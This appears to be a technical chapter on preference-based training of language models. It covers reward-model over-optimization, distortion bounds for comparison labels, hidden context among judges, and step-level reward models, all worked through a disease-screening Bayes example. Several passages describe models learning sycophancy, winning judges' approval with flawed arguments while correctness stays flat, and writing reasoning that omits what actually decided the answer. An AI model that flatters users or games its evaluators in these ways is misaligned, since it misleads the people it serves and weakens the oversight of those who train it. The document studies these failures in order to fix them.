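A thumbs rating isn't a comparison, so this case is weak evidence against pairwise labels in particular. The problem is that the user whose belief is in question also rates the response, so someone who thinks a positive test means a 90% chance of disease would be grading the reply that corrects them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training becomes more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, but they haven't tested this. Separate judges should help, though Sharma and colleagues used separate crowdworkers, who still sometimes preferred responses that agreed with the user.

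### When the score rises and quality falls

Even with good judges, a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from. If training for high scores goes on long enough, it produces some responses that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the regime in which increasing the measured reward lowers the true reward.

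In an early measurement of this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model. It labelled the comparisons, and a second reward model learned from those labels. The researchers could then optimize responses against the second model and see what happened to the gold score, which would have taken a huge number of human labels to measure. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

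gold score = d × (a − b ln d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The numbers a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero. It falls back to its starting value when d is e times as large, at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. For example, if a were 1 and b were 0.5, the gold score would reach 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4, fall to 0.98 at 25 and return to zero at 54.6. The score used in training could keep rising throughout.

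DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting the objective for response length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. It is also hard to predict how much additional labels would delay the peak. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found no explicit law for its effect.

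A developer can detect over-optimization by periodically testing the policy on questions whose answers can be checked reliably. For the screening problem, these could be versions with different disease rates, graded against the correct answers. If the average reward score keeps rising while accuracy falls, the developer should go back to the policy from before accuracy fell.

The check must not depend on the judges who supplied the labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model stood in for human judges, so the fall in its score corresponds to a fall in approval. New comparisons would reveal that fall, and adding them to the training data could help repair the reward model. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, however, approval rose while correctness stayed almost flat. New labels from the same judges would have suggested progress, and training on them could have strengthened the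 effect. This result isn't over-optimization by the strict definition, because correctness hardly fell.

### Making judges more accurate

One result from Wen and colleagues suggests that giving judges more time may not be enough, although they used a fixed time limit and didn't test a longer one. The verdicts behind their second reading reward came from people with no time limit, yet training on that reward still raised judges' acceptance of wrong responses from 41.0% to 65.1%. Those people had evaluated arguments by humans and GPT-4, not by the policy, so the reward model may have failed on arguments unlike any they had seen. Careful labels need to cover the responses that the policy later learns to write.

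Expertise in the general subject doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Wen and colleagues hired 20 programmers and kept the ten who passed a trial, but even these judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The study didn't compare them with stronger or weaker programmers, so it doesn't measure how much expertise helps. For the screening question, a judge should know how to apply Bayes' rule, which a good writer or editor may not.

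The value of correct labels has better evidence. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with misconceptions, generated 4,096 responses to each and selected the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses chosen by the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those chosen by an idealised selector that always preferred the truth. The correctness reward of Wen and colleagues also worked much better than the imitations of human judgement. But neither experiment gave human judges reference answers, so neither shows how much closer to perfect such answers would make their labels.

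For the screening question, a reference answer would help a judge reject response A but not response C, and a program can already compare responses with it.

Sharma and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no new labels. They added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored. The reward model then selected less sycophantic responses than it did without the request, but it was still far less effective than the idealised selector.

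Where no reference answer exists, a language model could write a critique for the judge to read, such as "this response ignores how rare the disease is". Suppose 75% of judges prefer A without help. If the critique changes the minds of a third of those judges, the judges split evenly and training no longer favours the error. If it changes the minds of two-thirds, 75% of all judges prefer the right answer, and the share of right answers after training rises to 50%. However, the critic may share the error, especially if it is a model that itself writes response A 90% of the time. Wen and colleagues list critiques, debates between models and automatically generated tests as possible aids, but note that most studies haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Success on obvious mistakes would be weak evidence that these aids work here, because the errors that survive training are the ones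 judges find hardest to see.

Replacing the human judge with a language model can introduce a new bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a language-model judge. When the judge's rubric emphasised values such as empathy or supportiveness, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rubric de-emphasised them. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

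In Wen and colleagues' tests, examining the model's internal activity could not replace accurate judges. A detector that used this activity spotted flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their RLHF-trained model.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the score instead. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making it more common. In the earlier example with ten ways of agreeing, the penalty would be 1.80 points. They haven't tested it in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so the developer still needs a reliable way to recognise false claims.

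## Why accurate comparisons can favour the worse way of reasoning

The previous section covered bad labels from judges who ran short of time, shared the error or favoured agreement. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove that training can settle on a poor way of answering even without these problems, because the labels show which response is better but not by how much. Their proof assumes that the judge always picks the better response and that the developer can request unlimited comparisons, including comparisons of new responses during training.

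### Choosing among methods the model already has

In the formal model, pretraining gives a language model a fixed set of m methods for answering, called circuits. Further training can't add methods and changes only which one the language model applies to which query. The language model first maps the query to one of a limited number of internal states, then picks a method according to that state, possibly at random. There are far more queries than states, so many queries share a state, and the language model chooses a method for them in the same way.

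Researchers still dispute whether training only selects among a model's existing abilities. Zhao and colleagues assume that it does, citing the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues and models that improved after training on a single problem or on worked solutions that contained mistakes. Their other assumption, that the model can't always identify the best method for a query, seems safer, because a trap often can't be detected until the model has worked through the problem.

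Each response has a utility, a single number that combines correctness, clarity, length and anything else the developer cares about. The developer wants the highest average utility over all queries. The judge sees two responses to the same query and picks the one with the higher utility.

### Three screening questions

We can treat the arguments in responses A, B and C as three such methods. Suppose users ask three equally common questions about the same test. In two of them, the disease affects half of the people tested, so the right answer is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.045), or 91%. A's argument gives "about 90%", which is close enough, although it still ignores the base rate. In the third question, the disease affects 1% of people, as before. A's argument fails there, and C's shortcut happens to work. B's calculation works every time but takes longer to read. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong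 one scores 0, and B's calculation loses 0.1 for its length.

| Method | Common disease, first question | Common disease, second question | Rare disease | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ignores the base rate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B, full calculation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| C, repeats the false-positive rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The pattern comes from an example by Zhao and colleagues, who use symbols where this version has 0.9. If the model can't tell the three questions apart when it picks a method, it should always use B.

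Standard RLHF picks A instead because A has the highest Borda count, shown in the last column of the table. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* defines the Borda count as a voting rule in which each voter ranks the m options and gives m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0. Each option's points are then added up. Here the questions are the voters and the methods are the options. A comes first twice and last once, so it gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points. B comes second every time and gets 3.

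Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if judges compare every pair of options equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model, as used in RLHF, ranks the options exactly as the Borda count does. This is because an option's Borda count is proportional to the share of comparisons it wins. Each method in the table takes part in six comparisons. A wins four, B three and C two.

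The fitted scores are 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C. The policy from the earlier sections uses these methods 90%, 2% and 8% of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, ideal training changes those shares to 97.8%, 0.9% and 1.3%. B, the valid method, loses more than half its probability even though every label was correct. Average utility per question rises only from 0.64 to 0.66, while a model that always used B would get 0.90.

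A different voting rule wouldn't help. A beats each of the other methods on two of the three questions, so a majority rule would pick it too. No rule can be right in every such case. Suppose readers found B's calculation so tedious that it was worth only 0.1 on each question. B's total would fall to 0.3, making A, with 2, the best method. But B would still come second on every question, so the judge would produce the same labels, and an algorithm given only those labels couldn't distinguish the two cases.

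The loss occurs only because the model has to use one method for all three questions. If it could tell the questions apart, comparisons would teach it to use A for the common disease and C for the rare one, for a perfect total of 3. The arguments in A and C are both invalid, but the utilities in this example count only the answer and its length. A developer who cares about valid reasoning has to ask the judge to value it.

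### Two lower bounds

Zhao and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, a term from voting theory:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

A distortion of 1 means no loss. Their first theorem covers every starting model and every training algorithm that uses only comparisons. For each combination there is some set of utilities for which

distortion ≥ Ω(√m)

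The symbol Ω means "at least a constant multiple of", so the possible loss grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of methods. The theorem assumes far more queries than methods or internal states. It holds even when the utilities of all the methods add up to 1 on each query, which prevents any query from mattering much more than the rest.

The proof divides the queries into k groups, with k no larger than √m, and assigns each group a different top-ranked method. A random division spreads each group almost evenly over the internal states. With enough queries, at least one division does this for every assignment of queries to states that training could produce, so the model can't separate the groups. Because probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the model must give at least one of the k top-ranked methods a probability of 1/k or less in each state. The proof then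 sets the utilities so that the group that ranks the neglected method first values it at nearly 1 and the other methods at almost nothing. For all other groups, every method is worth about 1/m. These utilities leave the rankings unchanged, so the algorithm would have received the same labels and produced the same model.

With 100 methods, ten groups and one internal state, the trained model gets an average utility of at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. A model that always used the neglected method would get 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, nearly six times as much.

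The second theorem lets the judge make mistakes in a way that carries information. The judge prefers one response to another with probability u₁ / (u₁ + u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities. This is a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which utilities enter directly instead of as exponents. The bound gets worse:

distortion ≥ Ω(m)

This happens even though the labels now reveal more, because the theorem also drops the condition that utilities add up to 1, so some queries can matter far more than others. Under this formula, the judge picks the better response 90% of the time whether the two responses are worth 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.009 and 0.001. The labels therefore reveal the ratio of two utilities on one query but not how much the query matters.

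Both theorems are worst-case results, and they rule out a guarantee that comparisons will lead to a nearly optimal model. The utilities in the proofs are chosen to make the algorithm fail, so the theorems don't show how often such a loss occurs in real training. That frequency depends on whether useful ways of reasoning resemble B in the table, which loses narrowly to A on two questions and beats it by a wide margin on the third.

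### An experiment on backtracking

Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking fits this description. A model backtracks when it stops to recheck or redo a step, often with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". They examined the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's responses to ten problems and found that the great majority of backtracking corrected nothing. Each needless check makes a response slightly longer, but a model that can't tell when it has made a mistake may do best to check often.

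To test whether judges penalise backtracking, the researchers used questions from MATH and from LiveBench, a collection of recent test questions. They used 50 questions according to the paper's main text, or 50 from each set according to an appendix. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten responses to each question. The researchers kept the correct ones and paired a response that backtracked with one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro then judged each pair, given either instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT or a short request to pick the better solution. The main test compared the shortest response without backtracking to the longest with it, and a further test compared the shortest of each kind.

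| Pair | Instructions | MATH: prefers no backtracking | LiveBench: prefers no backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest without, longest with | InstructGPT-style | 78% | 52% |
| Shortest without, longest with | Short | 94% | 70% |
| Shortest of each | InstructGPT-style | 72% | 56% |
| Shortest of each | Short | 78% | 70% |

The preference against backtracking is strong on MATH and remains after partly controlling for length. On LiveBench it is doubtful under the longer instructions. In the main test there, the judge chose the response with backtracking 41% of the time and the one without it 52% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance with about 50 pairs. The instructions also matter, because the InstructGPT-style version warns against "overly long or rambling answers" and the short version says that both solutions are correct, which leaves little except style to judge.

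A bigger weakness is that the researchers removed every pair in which one response was wrong, even though backtracking is most valuable when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. They tested only cases like the two questions in the table on which A's argument works. Ordinary preference data would also include pairs in which the careful response is right and the direct one is wrong, and an accurate judge would prefer the careful response in those pairs. The researchers also trained no model and used no human judges. Their experiment supports the claim that a judge may penalize unnecessary care, but it doesn't show that these penalties outweigh the comparisons that careful reasoning wins.

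### What inconsistent judges reveal

One reply is that real judges aren't perfectly consistent, and under the Bradley-Terry model, how consistently they choose one answer over another indicates how strongly they prefer it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that comparisons can identify the best policy in that case.

Suppose the utilities in the table for the screening questions are Bradley-Terry scores. On the common disease, A's argument leads B's by only 0.1, and the judge prefers it 52% of the time. On the rare disease, B's leads by 0.9, and the judge prefers it 71% of the time. Over the three questions, B's argument wins 55% of its comparisons with A's and has the highest Borda count, so training would now favour the valid method. If the judge were consistent enough to pick the better response more than 80% of the time at a gap of 0.1, A's argument would have the highest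 count again.

The reply therefore works only if a judge's mistakes depend on the stakes in just the right way. Zhao and colleagues doubt that this holds for reasoning, and note that a developer would also need to know the exact relationship between noise and utility. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a counterexample. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign both improvements the same importance. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, which can't reveal how often judges would choose each response. A reward model can pool similar pairs, but its estimate depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

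### Ratings, ties and instructions

A more direct remedy is to ask judges how much better one response is than the other. In the example, a judge could report that A's argument is better by 0.1 on each of the two common-disease questions and that B's is better by 0.9 on the other. These differences add up to 0.7 in favour of B, which is the difference between their totals. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression trained on numerical ratings recovers the average utility of each option.

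A developer may not need many ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule, Acceptable Range Voting, that combines rankings with a number of ratings proportional to (log m)² and keeps distortion below a constant for any m. Queries take the place of voters here, so the rule presumably needs that number of ratings for each query. The ratings must also reflect true utility, but Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons partly because people found it hard to give consistent scores.

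Whitfill and Slocum try to get around that difficulty by asking five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. Replacing a reply that consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a proper answer was worth 6.34 to a labeller, while a slightly more formal and informative answer to another question was worth 0.13. The labellers estimated that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. The researchers then trained models to match these amounts instead of the binary choices. On held-out pairs, the models' squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower than that of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

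This is good evidence that the amounts contain some consistent information, but the test measures the same quantity that one of the models was trained on, which gives that model an advantage. Whitfill and Slocum also report higher scores on Arena-Hard, but that benchmark measures preferences, so the result doesn't show that reasoning improved. The labellers did not pay the amounts they gave, and the method assumes that an improvement worth $5 to a labeller is five times as valuable as one worth $1.

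Zhao and colleagues suggest another way to use judges without asking for numbers. Judges are told to declare a tie unless one response is clearly better. In the screening example, A and B would then tie on the common disease, B and C would tie on the rare one, and B would win its other comparisons. With half a point for each tie, B would have 4.5 points, A 3 and C 1.5. This works because the small differences in the example are unimportant. It would fail in a task where small differences matter, and it can't be used when judges must pick a winner, as Nvidia required its judges to do.

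The developer can also tell judges to reward the careful method even where it wasn't needed. This is probably the best remedy for a known fault. Someone correcting base-rate neglect already knows which method to reward, and judges who follow the instruction will prefer B's calculation on all three questions. The trained model will then write longer answers than necessary for common diseases, with a penalty of 0.1 each time. Zhao and colleagues object that developers also want training to find good methods that nobody has thought of, and they can't write instructions for those. Their result is a stronger argument against using comparisons to discover ways of reasoning than against using them to correct a specific error.

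### Judges who disagree with one another

The loss can also occur on a single question if judges want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the judges but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university applications. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a form of US financial aid, while high-income students would rather see something else. Suppose 80% of students have high incomes and lose 0.1 from a mention of the grant, while the others gain 1. Mentioning it gives the average student a gain of 0.12, but four in five comparisons favour the answer that omits it.

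Hidden context doesn't always cause this. Under mild conditions, the Borda count gives the same order as average utility if the differences between judges have the same random distribution for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can recover that order from comparisons in every case. A developer of the screening model could create the problem by accident by having half the judges grade the reasoning and half grade brevity. The labels for B and C would then reflect both standards, and the reward model would have no record of which judge used which standard.

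Distributional preference learning, a proposed remedy, predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests that judges applied different standards. The test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some judges chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Scoring each response by the low end of its predicted range cut this to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method can flag disagreement but can't determine how much each judge cares.

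Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be when each judge follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own. Let s measure how reliably a judge's choices follow that judge's own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. If each judge supplies one comparison, no algorithm can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

when there are many possible responses. At s = 1, a judge picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 73% of cases, and the bound is 1.08. At s = 5 the judge does so in 99% of cases, and the bound rises to 2.5. As with the screening questions, consistent choices hide how much a judge cares.

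The proof uses a population in which a small minority strongly favours one response and the majority slightly prefers all the others. Gölz and colleagues balance the two groups so that both responses in any comparison are equally likely to be chosen, so the labels give no information about which response the minority favours.

Standard RLHF can do worse than this minimum. For large s and without a KL constraint, its worst-case distortion is at least about s, twice the lower bound. With a constraint, distortion can grow exponentially in s, although the example that shows this draws the compared responses from a very different distribution than the reference policy. It is not known whether this can happen when the two distributions match. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to standard RLHF, always reaches the minimum. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would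 beat in more than half of comparisons. This protects against some bad aggregation, but on the three screening questions with a perfectly accurate judge, it would also choose A, because A wins two-thirds of its comparisons with either rival.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, try to reduce the loss by giving different users different responses. They assume that each user's groups are known, for example from account settings. Their algorithm needs one comparison per user and achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues in every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the policy is allowed to always give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test that simulated one comparison per person from ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-off group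 averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. The gain depends on group membership predicting what users want. If it reveals nothing about their preferences, the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues still applies.

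## Checking and grading the steps of the reasoning

### Testing whether the correction generalizes

Worst-case theorems don't show whether a particular correction worked, so a developer has to test the trained model. Repeating the original question isn't enough, because B's calculation and C's shortcut both give "about 9%". The developer can tell the methods apart by using the version in which the disease affects 10% of people, where valid reasoning gives 53%, A's habit gives 90% and C's shortcut gives 9%.

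In this version, a model that merely repeats the base rate would answer 10%, which is still hard to distinguish from C's 9%. Raising the false-positive rate to 20% fixes that. The right answer becomes 33%, while A's habit gives 90%, C's shortcut gives 20%, and repeating the base rate gives 10%. A disease that affects half the people tested would be a poor choice, because A's habit would give nearly the right answer. Before adding a problem, the developer should work out what answer each known faulty method would give.

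The test should also include problems from other subjects where the same error can occur. Suppose 1 in 1,000 card payments is fraudulent, and an alarm catches 95% of frauds but also flags 2% of honest payments. A flagged payment then has only a 4.5% chance of being fraudulent. Some problems should describe rare and common events without giving percentages, since people often ask questions that way. A few should have a large number as the answer, such as the share of ill people who test positive, which is 90% however rare the disease is. A model that has learned to prefer small percentages will fail these. Neither the problems nor close copies of them should appear in the training data.

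A small test can easily mislead. Suppose the developer hopes that training cut reasoning errors from 30% of responses to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing changed, the developer needs this many cases before training and as many after:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% takes about 1,250 cases each time. With only 50 cases each time, the difference between the two error rates has a standard error of almost 9 points, so a fall of 10 points could well be luck. The cases should be different problems, because 290 responses to one question measure the error rate on only that question. Using the same problems before and after usually lowers the number needed, because much of the variation between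 problems cancels out.

Someone also has to grade the right answers step by step, without knowing which version of the model wrote them. A developer who wants 290 right answers to grade needs about 580 problems if the model answers half of them correctly. Valid responses are worth reporting both as a share of all responses and as a share of right answers. In the earlier reweighting example, valid responses rose from 2% to 17% of all responses but stayed at 20% of right answers.

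On hard problems, solutions with the right final answer often contain an invalid step. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the first invalid step in solutions written by 12 open language models. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found an invalid step in 3.5% on GSM8K (school problems), 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two benchmarks are mostly olympiad problems. The models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. But the share rose with difficulty for every model tested, so a low rate on easy problems is poor evidence of a low rate on hard ones.

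### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Grading the steps checks the model's written reasoning, which may not show how it reached its answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues caution in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) that most of the reasoning may take place in the network's internal activity.

Later experiments support the caution. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models changed their answers to the hinted ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the general finding that readable reasoning can omit what decided the answer.

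This is another reason to vary the numbers. If a model writes out Bayes' rule but gets its answer another way, its answers will probably stop matching the calculation once the prevalence changes. A developer can also change a number in the middle of a written calculation and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same when it should have changed, the written steps didn't determine it. Neither test shows how the model computed its answer, but both are harder to pass with a plausible explanation alone.

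### How people label steps

If the test shows that the model still reaches right answers through invalid steps, the developer can collect labels for individual steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. They treated every step before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After cleaning the data, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

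*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger dataset collected by OpenAI. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to it. Labellers could join the main phase only if they agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

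For most of the data collection, labellers stopped at the first negative step, because the steps after a mistake are hard to grade. If a response wrongly counts 90 false positives instead of 891 and then divides correctly, labellers may disagree about whether the division is valid. Stopping early also saves work.

To get more informative labels, OpenAI mostly showed labellers solutions that the current reward model scored highly but whose final answer was wrong, since each of these had to contain a mistake the reward model had missed. In a small simulation, random selection needed about 2.6 times as many labels as a similar method to reach the same performance. But as a result of OpenAI's selection, only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer. A developer worried about response C would instead have to seek out right answers with doubtful reasoning.

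### Training on step labels

A step-level reward model reads the prompt and the response up to the end of a step, then predicts the label for that step. Training minimises −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's label. To compare whole responses, Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. If the four steps of response B get 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, their product is 0.87. If response C gets 0.98 for restating the question and 0.05 for the shortcut, its product is 0.05.

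Multiplying the step scores together favours short responses. If every step scores 0.95, a two-step response gets 0.90 and a ten-step response gets 0.60, although no single step is worse. Using the lowest step score instead avoids most of this bias, but Lightman and colleagues got their best results with the product.

The simplest use of these scores is to pick the best of several responses without changing the policy. To change the policy, a developer can add the score for the whole response to the reward, or give a separate reward at the end of each step. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, do the latter with several graders, each trained to find one type of error. The reward for a token is

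sum over graders of (weight × score of the segment ending at this token) − β ln(π(token) / π_ref(token))

where the sum is zero unless a segment ends there. With a weight of 0.5, a sentence containing a false claim gets −0.5 at its last token, and a correct sentence gets +0.5. The critic in PPO then estimates how much earlier tokens contributed. This makes the credit assignment described earlier easier, because a wrong division no longer costs the correct counting before it as much.

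In the example policy, suppose a right answer earns 2 points and valid reasoning another 2. B now scores 4, C stays at 2 and A at 0. With β = 0.5, ideal training gives:

| Response | Reference probability | Score | exp(score/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong answer | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| B, valid method | 0.02 | 4 | 2,981 | 59.6 | 0.92 |
| C, right answer by a shortcut | 0.08 | 2 | 54.6 | 4.37 | 0.07 |

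When the score depended only on the answer, B reached 0.17 and C reached 0.69. Adding two points for valid reasoning reverses their order, even though the policy initially wrote C four times as often as B.

### The first comparisons of steps and outcomes

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K problems. One version was trained to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions, which show every step. Another was trained only on its own solutions that reached the right answer. At test time, each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Annotators then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each version for invalid steps.

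| Training | Chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with an invalid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own right-answer solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

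Final answers were about equally accurate whether or not the model had seen worked steps, but the quality of the reasoning differed. Evaluating only the answers would have missed most of that difference. The percentages are rough because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if only errors found by both raters counted, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. For human-written solutions, the range was 4.8% to 18.0%, so the human rate is lower under either rule. Some of the errors were in the wording. In one example, the arithmetic was right but the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

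Surprisingly, the last two rows show that a reward model trained only on final answers cut invalid reasoning almost as much as one trained on steps, with a difference of about two responses out of 200. The answer-trained model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising sound steps was easier for the network than working out the answer. They warn that the result may depend on the subject, because in school mathematics an invalid step seldom leads to the right answer. The screening question is an exception, since response C's outcome label is positive every time, so training a reward model on that question alone gives it no signal to score the shortcut lower.

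Lightman and colleagues found a larger advantage for step labels on harder problems. Their models were based on GPT-4, and each reward model chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The step-trained model chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-trained model and 69.6% for majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the corresponding figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%. The step-trained model also regularly picked correct solutions to problems that the generating model solved only a few per cent of the time, which is roughly the situation of response B.

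The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The researchers repeated it with small models trained on identical data, using the large step-trained model instead of people to label the solutions. Step labels again did better than outcome labels at every quantity of data. Outcome labels from the large model, which could reject a right answer with bad reasoning, did better than labels from an automatic check of the answer. This suggests that part of the weakness of outcome labels comes from responses like C.

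These tests still scored the chosen solution by whether its final answer was right. OpenAI also deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the study shows that step labels make a better selector, but not that they change how a policy reasons.

Wu and colleagues did train a policy, but on answering questions from supplied passages rather than on mathematics. Annotators marked irrelevant phrases, false or unsupported sentences, and missing information. Marking one response took about six minutes, as long as comparing all six pairs among four responses. An ordinary reward model trained on the same annotators' preferences predicted only 57.2% of held-out preferences correctly. The three specialised graders, one for each kind of error, were right 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% of the time, though on narrower tasks.

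Judges preferred the policy trained with specialised graders in 30.5% of comparisons and the policy trained on preferences in 24.5%, with the rest tied. The lead is small but notable, because the first policy was not trained on preferences. Another experiment isolated the effect of location by using the same toxicity detector to reward GPT-2 either once per response or after every sentence. The average worst-case toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward per response and to 0.081 with a reward after every sentence. The models were small and old, and neither experiment tested multi-step reasoning, but the position of an error should be useful information there too.

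### Labelling steps without people

Having people label each step is so expensive that most later work has tried to automate it. *StepWiser* (2025) calls human annotation of every step generally infeasible for larger and more varied datasets. The usual substitute is to have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it gets the right answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a faster version that uses binary search to find the first faulty step. For a 16-step solution, it tests about four positions instead of 16.

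These labels measure the chance of success from a step, not whether the step is valid. C's shortcut therefore gets a positive label, just as it earned credit from the critic described earlier. The method can also label a sound step wrong. If a model completes a valid but difficult argument only 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in 66% of cases.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the damage by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of step labels and testing each version in two ways. In the first test, the model chose one of eight solutions, and the researchers checked the chosen solution's final answer. In the second, ProcessBench, the model had to name the first invalid step or declare the whole solution valid. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy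 on faulty solutions and accuracy on valid ones, so a model that rejects every solution scores zero.

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Right answers when choosing from eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of eight continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. Training on human labels was by far the best for finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but none of the three versions beat a majority vote (66.2%) at choosing answers. On the hardest problems, the grader trained on continuations accepted only 54% of the fully valid solutions, against 86% for the grader trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues also report that existing graders often gave their lowest step score to the final answer, which suggests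 they were scoring the outcome rather than the steps. A developer who compares step-level reward models only by the answers they select could therefore choose the wrong one.

Filtering the training data helps. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on the location of the first error. Training on the remaining data, about 40% of the original set, worked about as well on ProcessBench as training on the full set with the judge's labels. This filter alone wouldn't catch response C if the judge made the same mistake as the policy.

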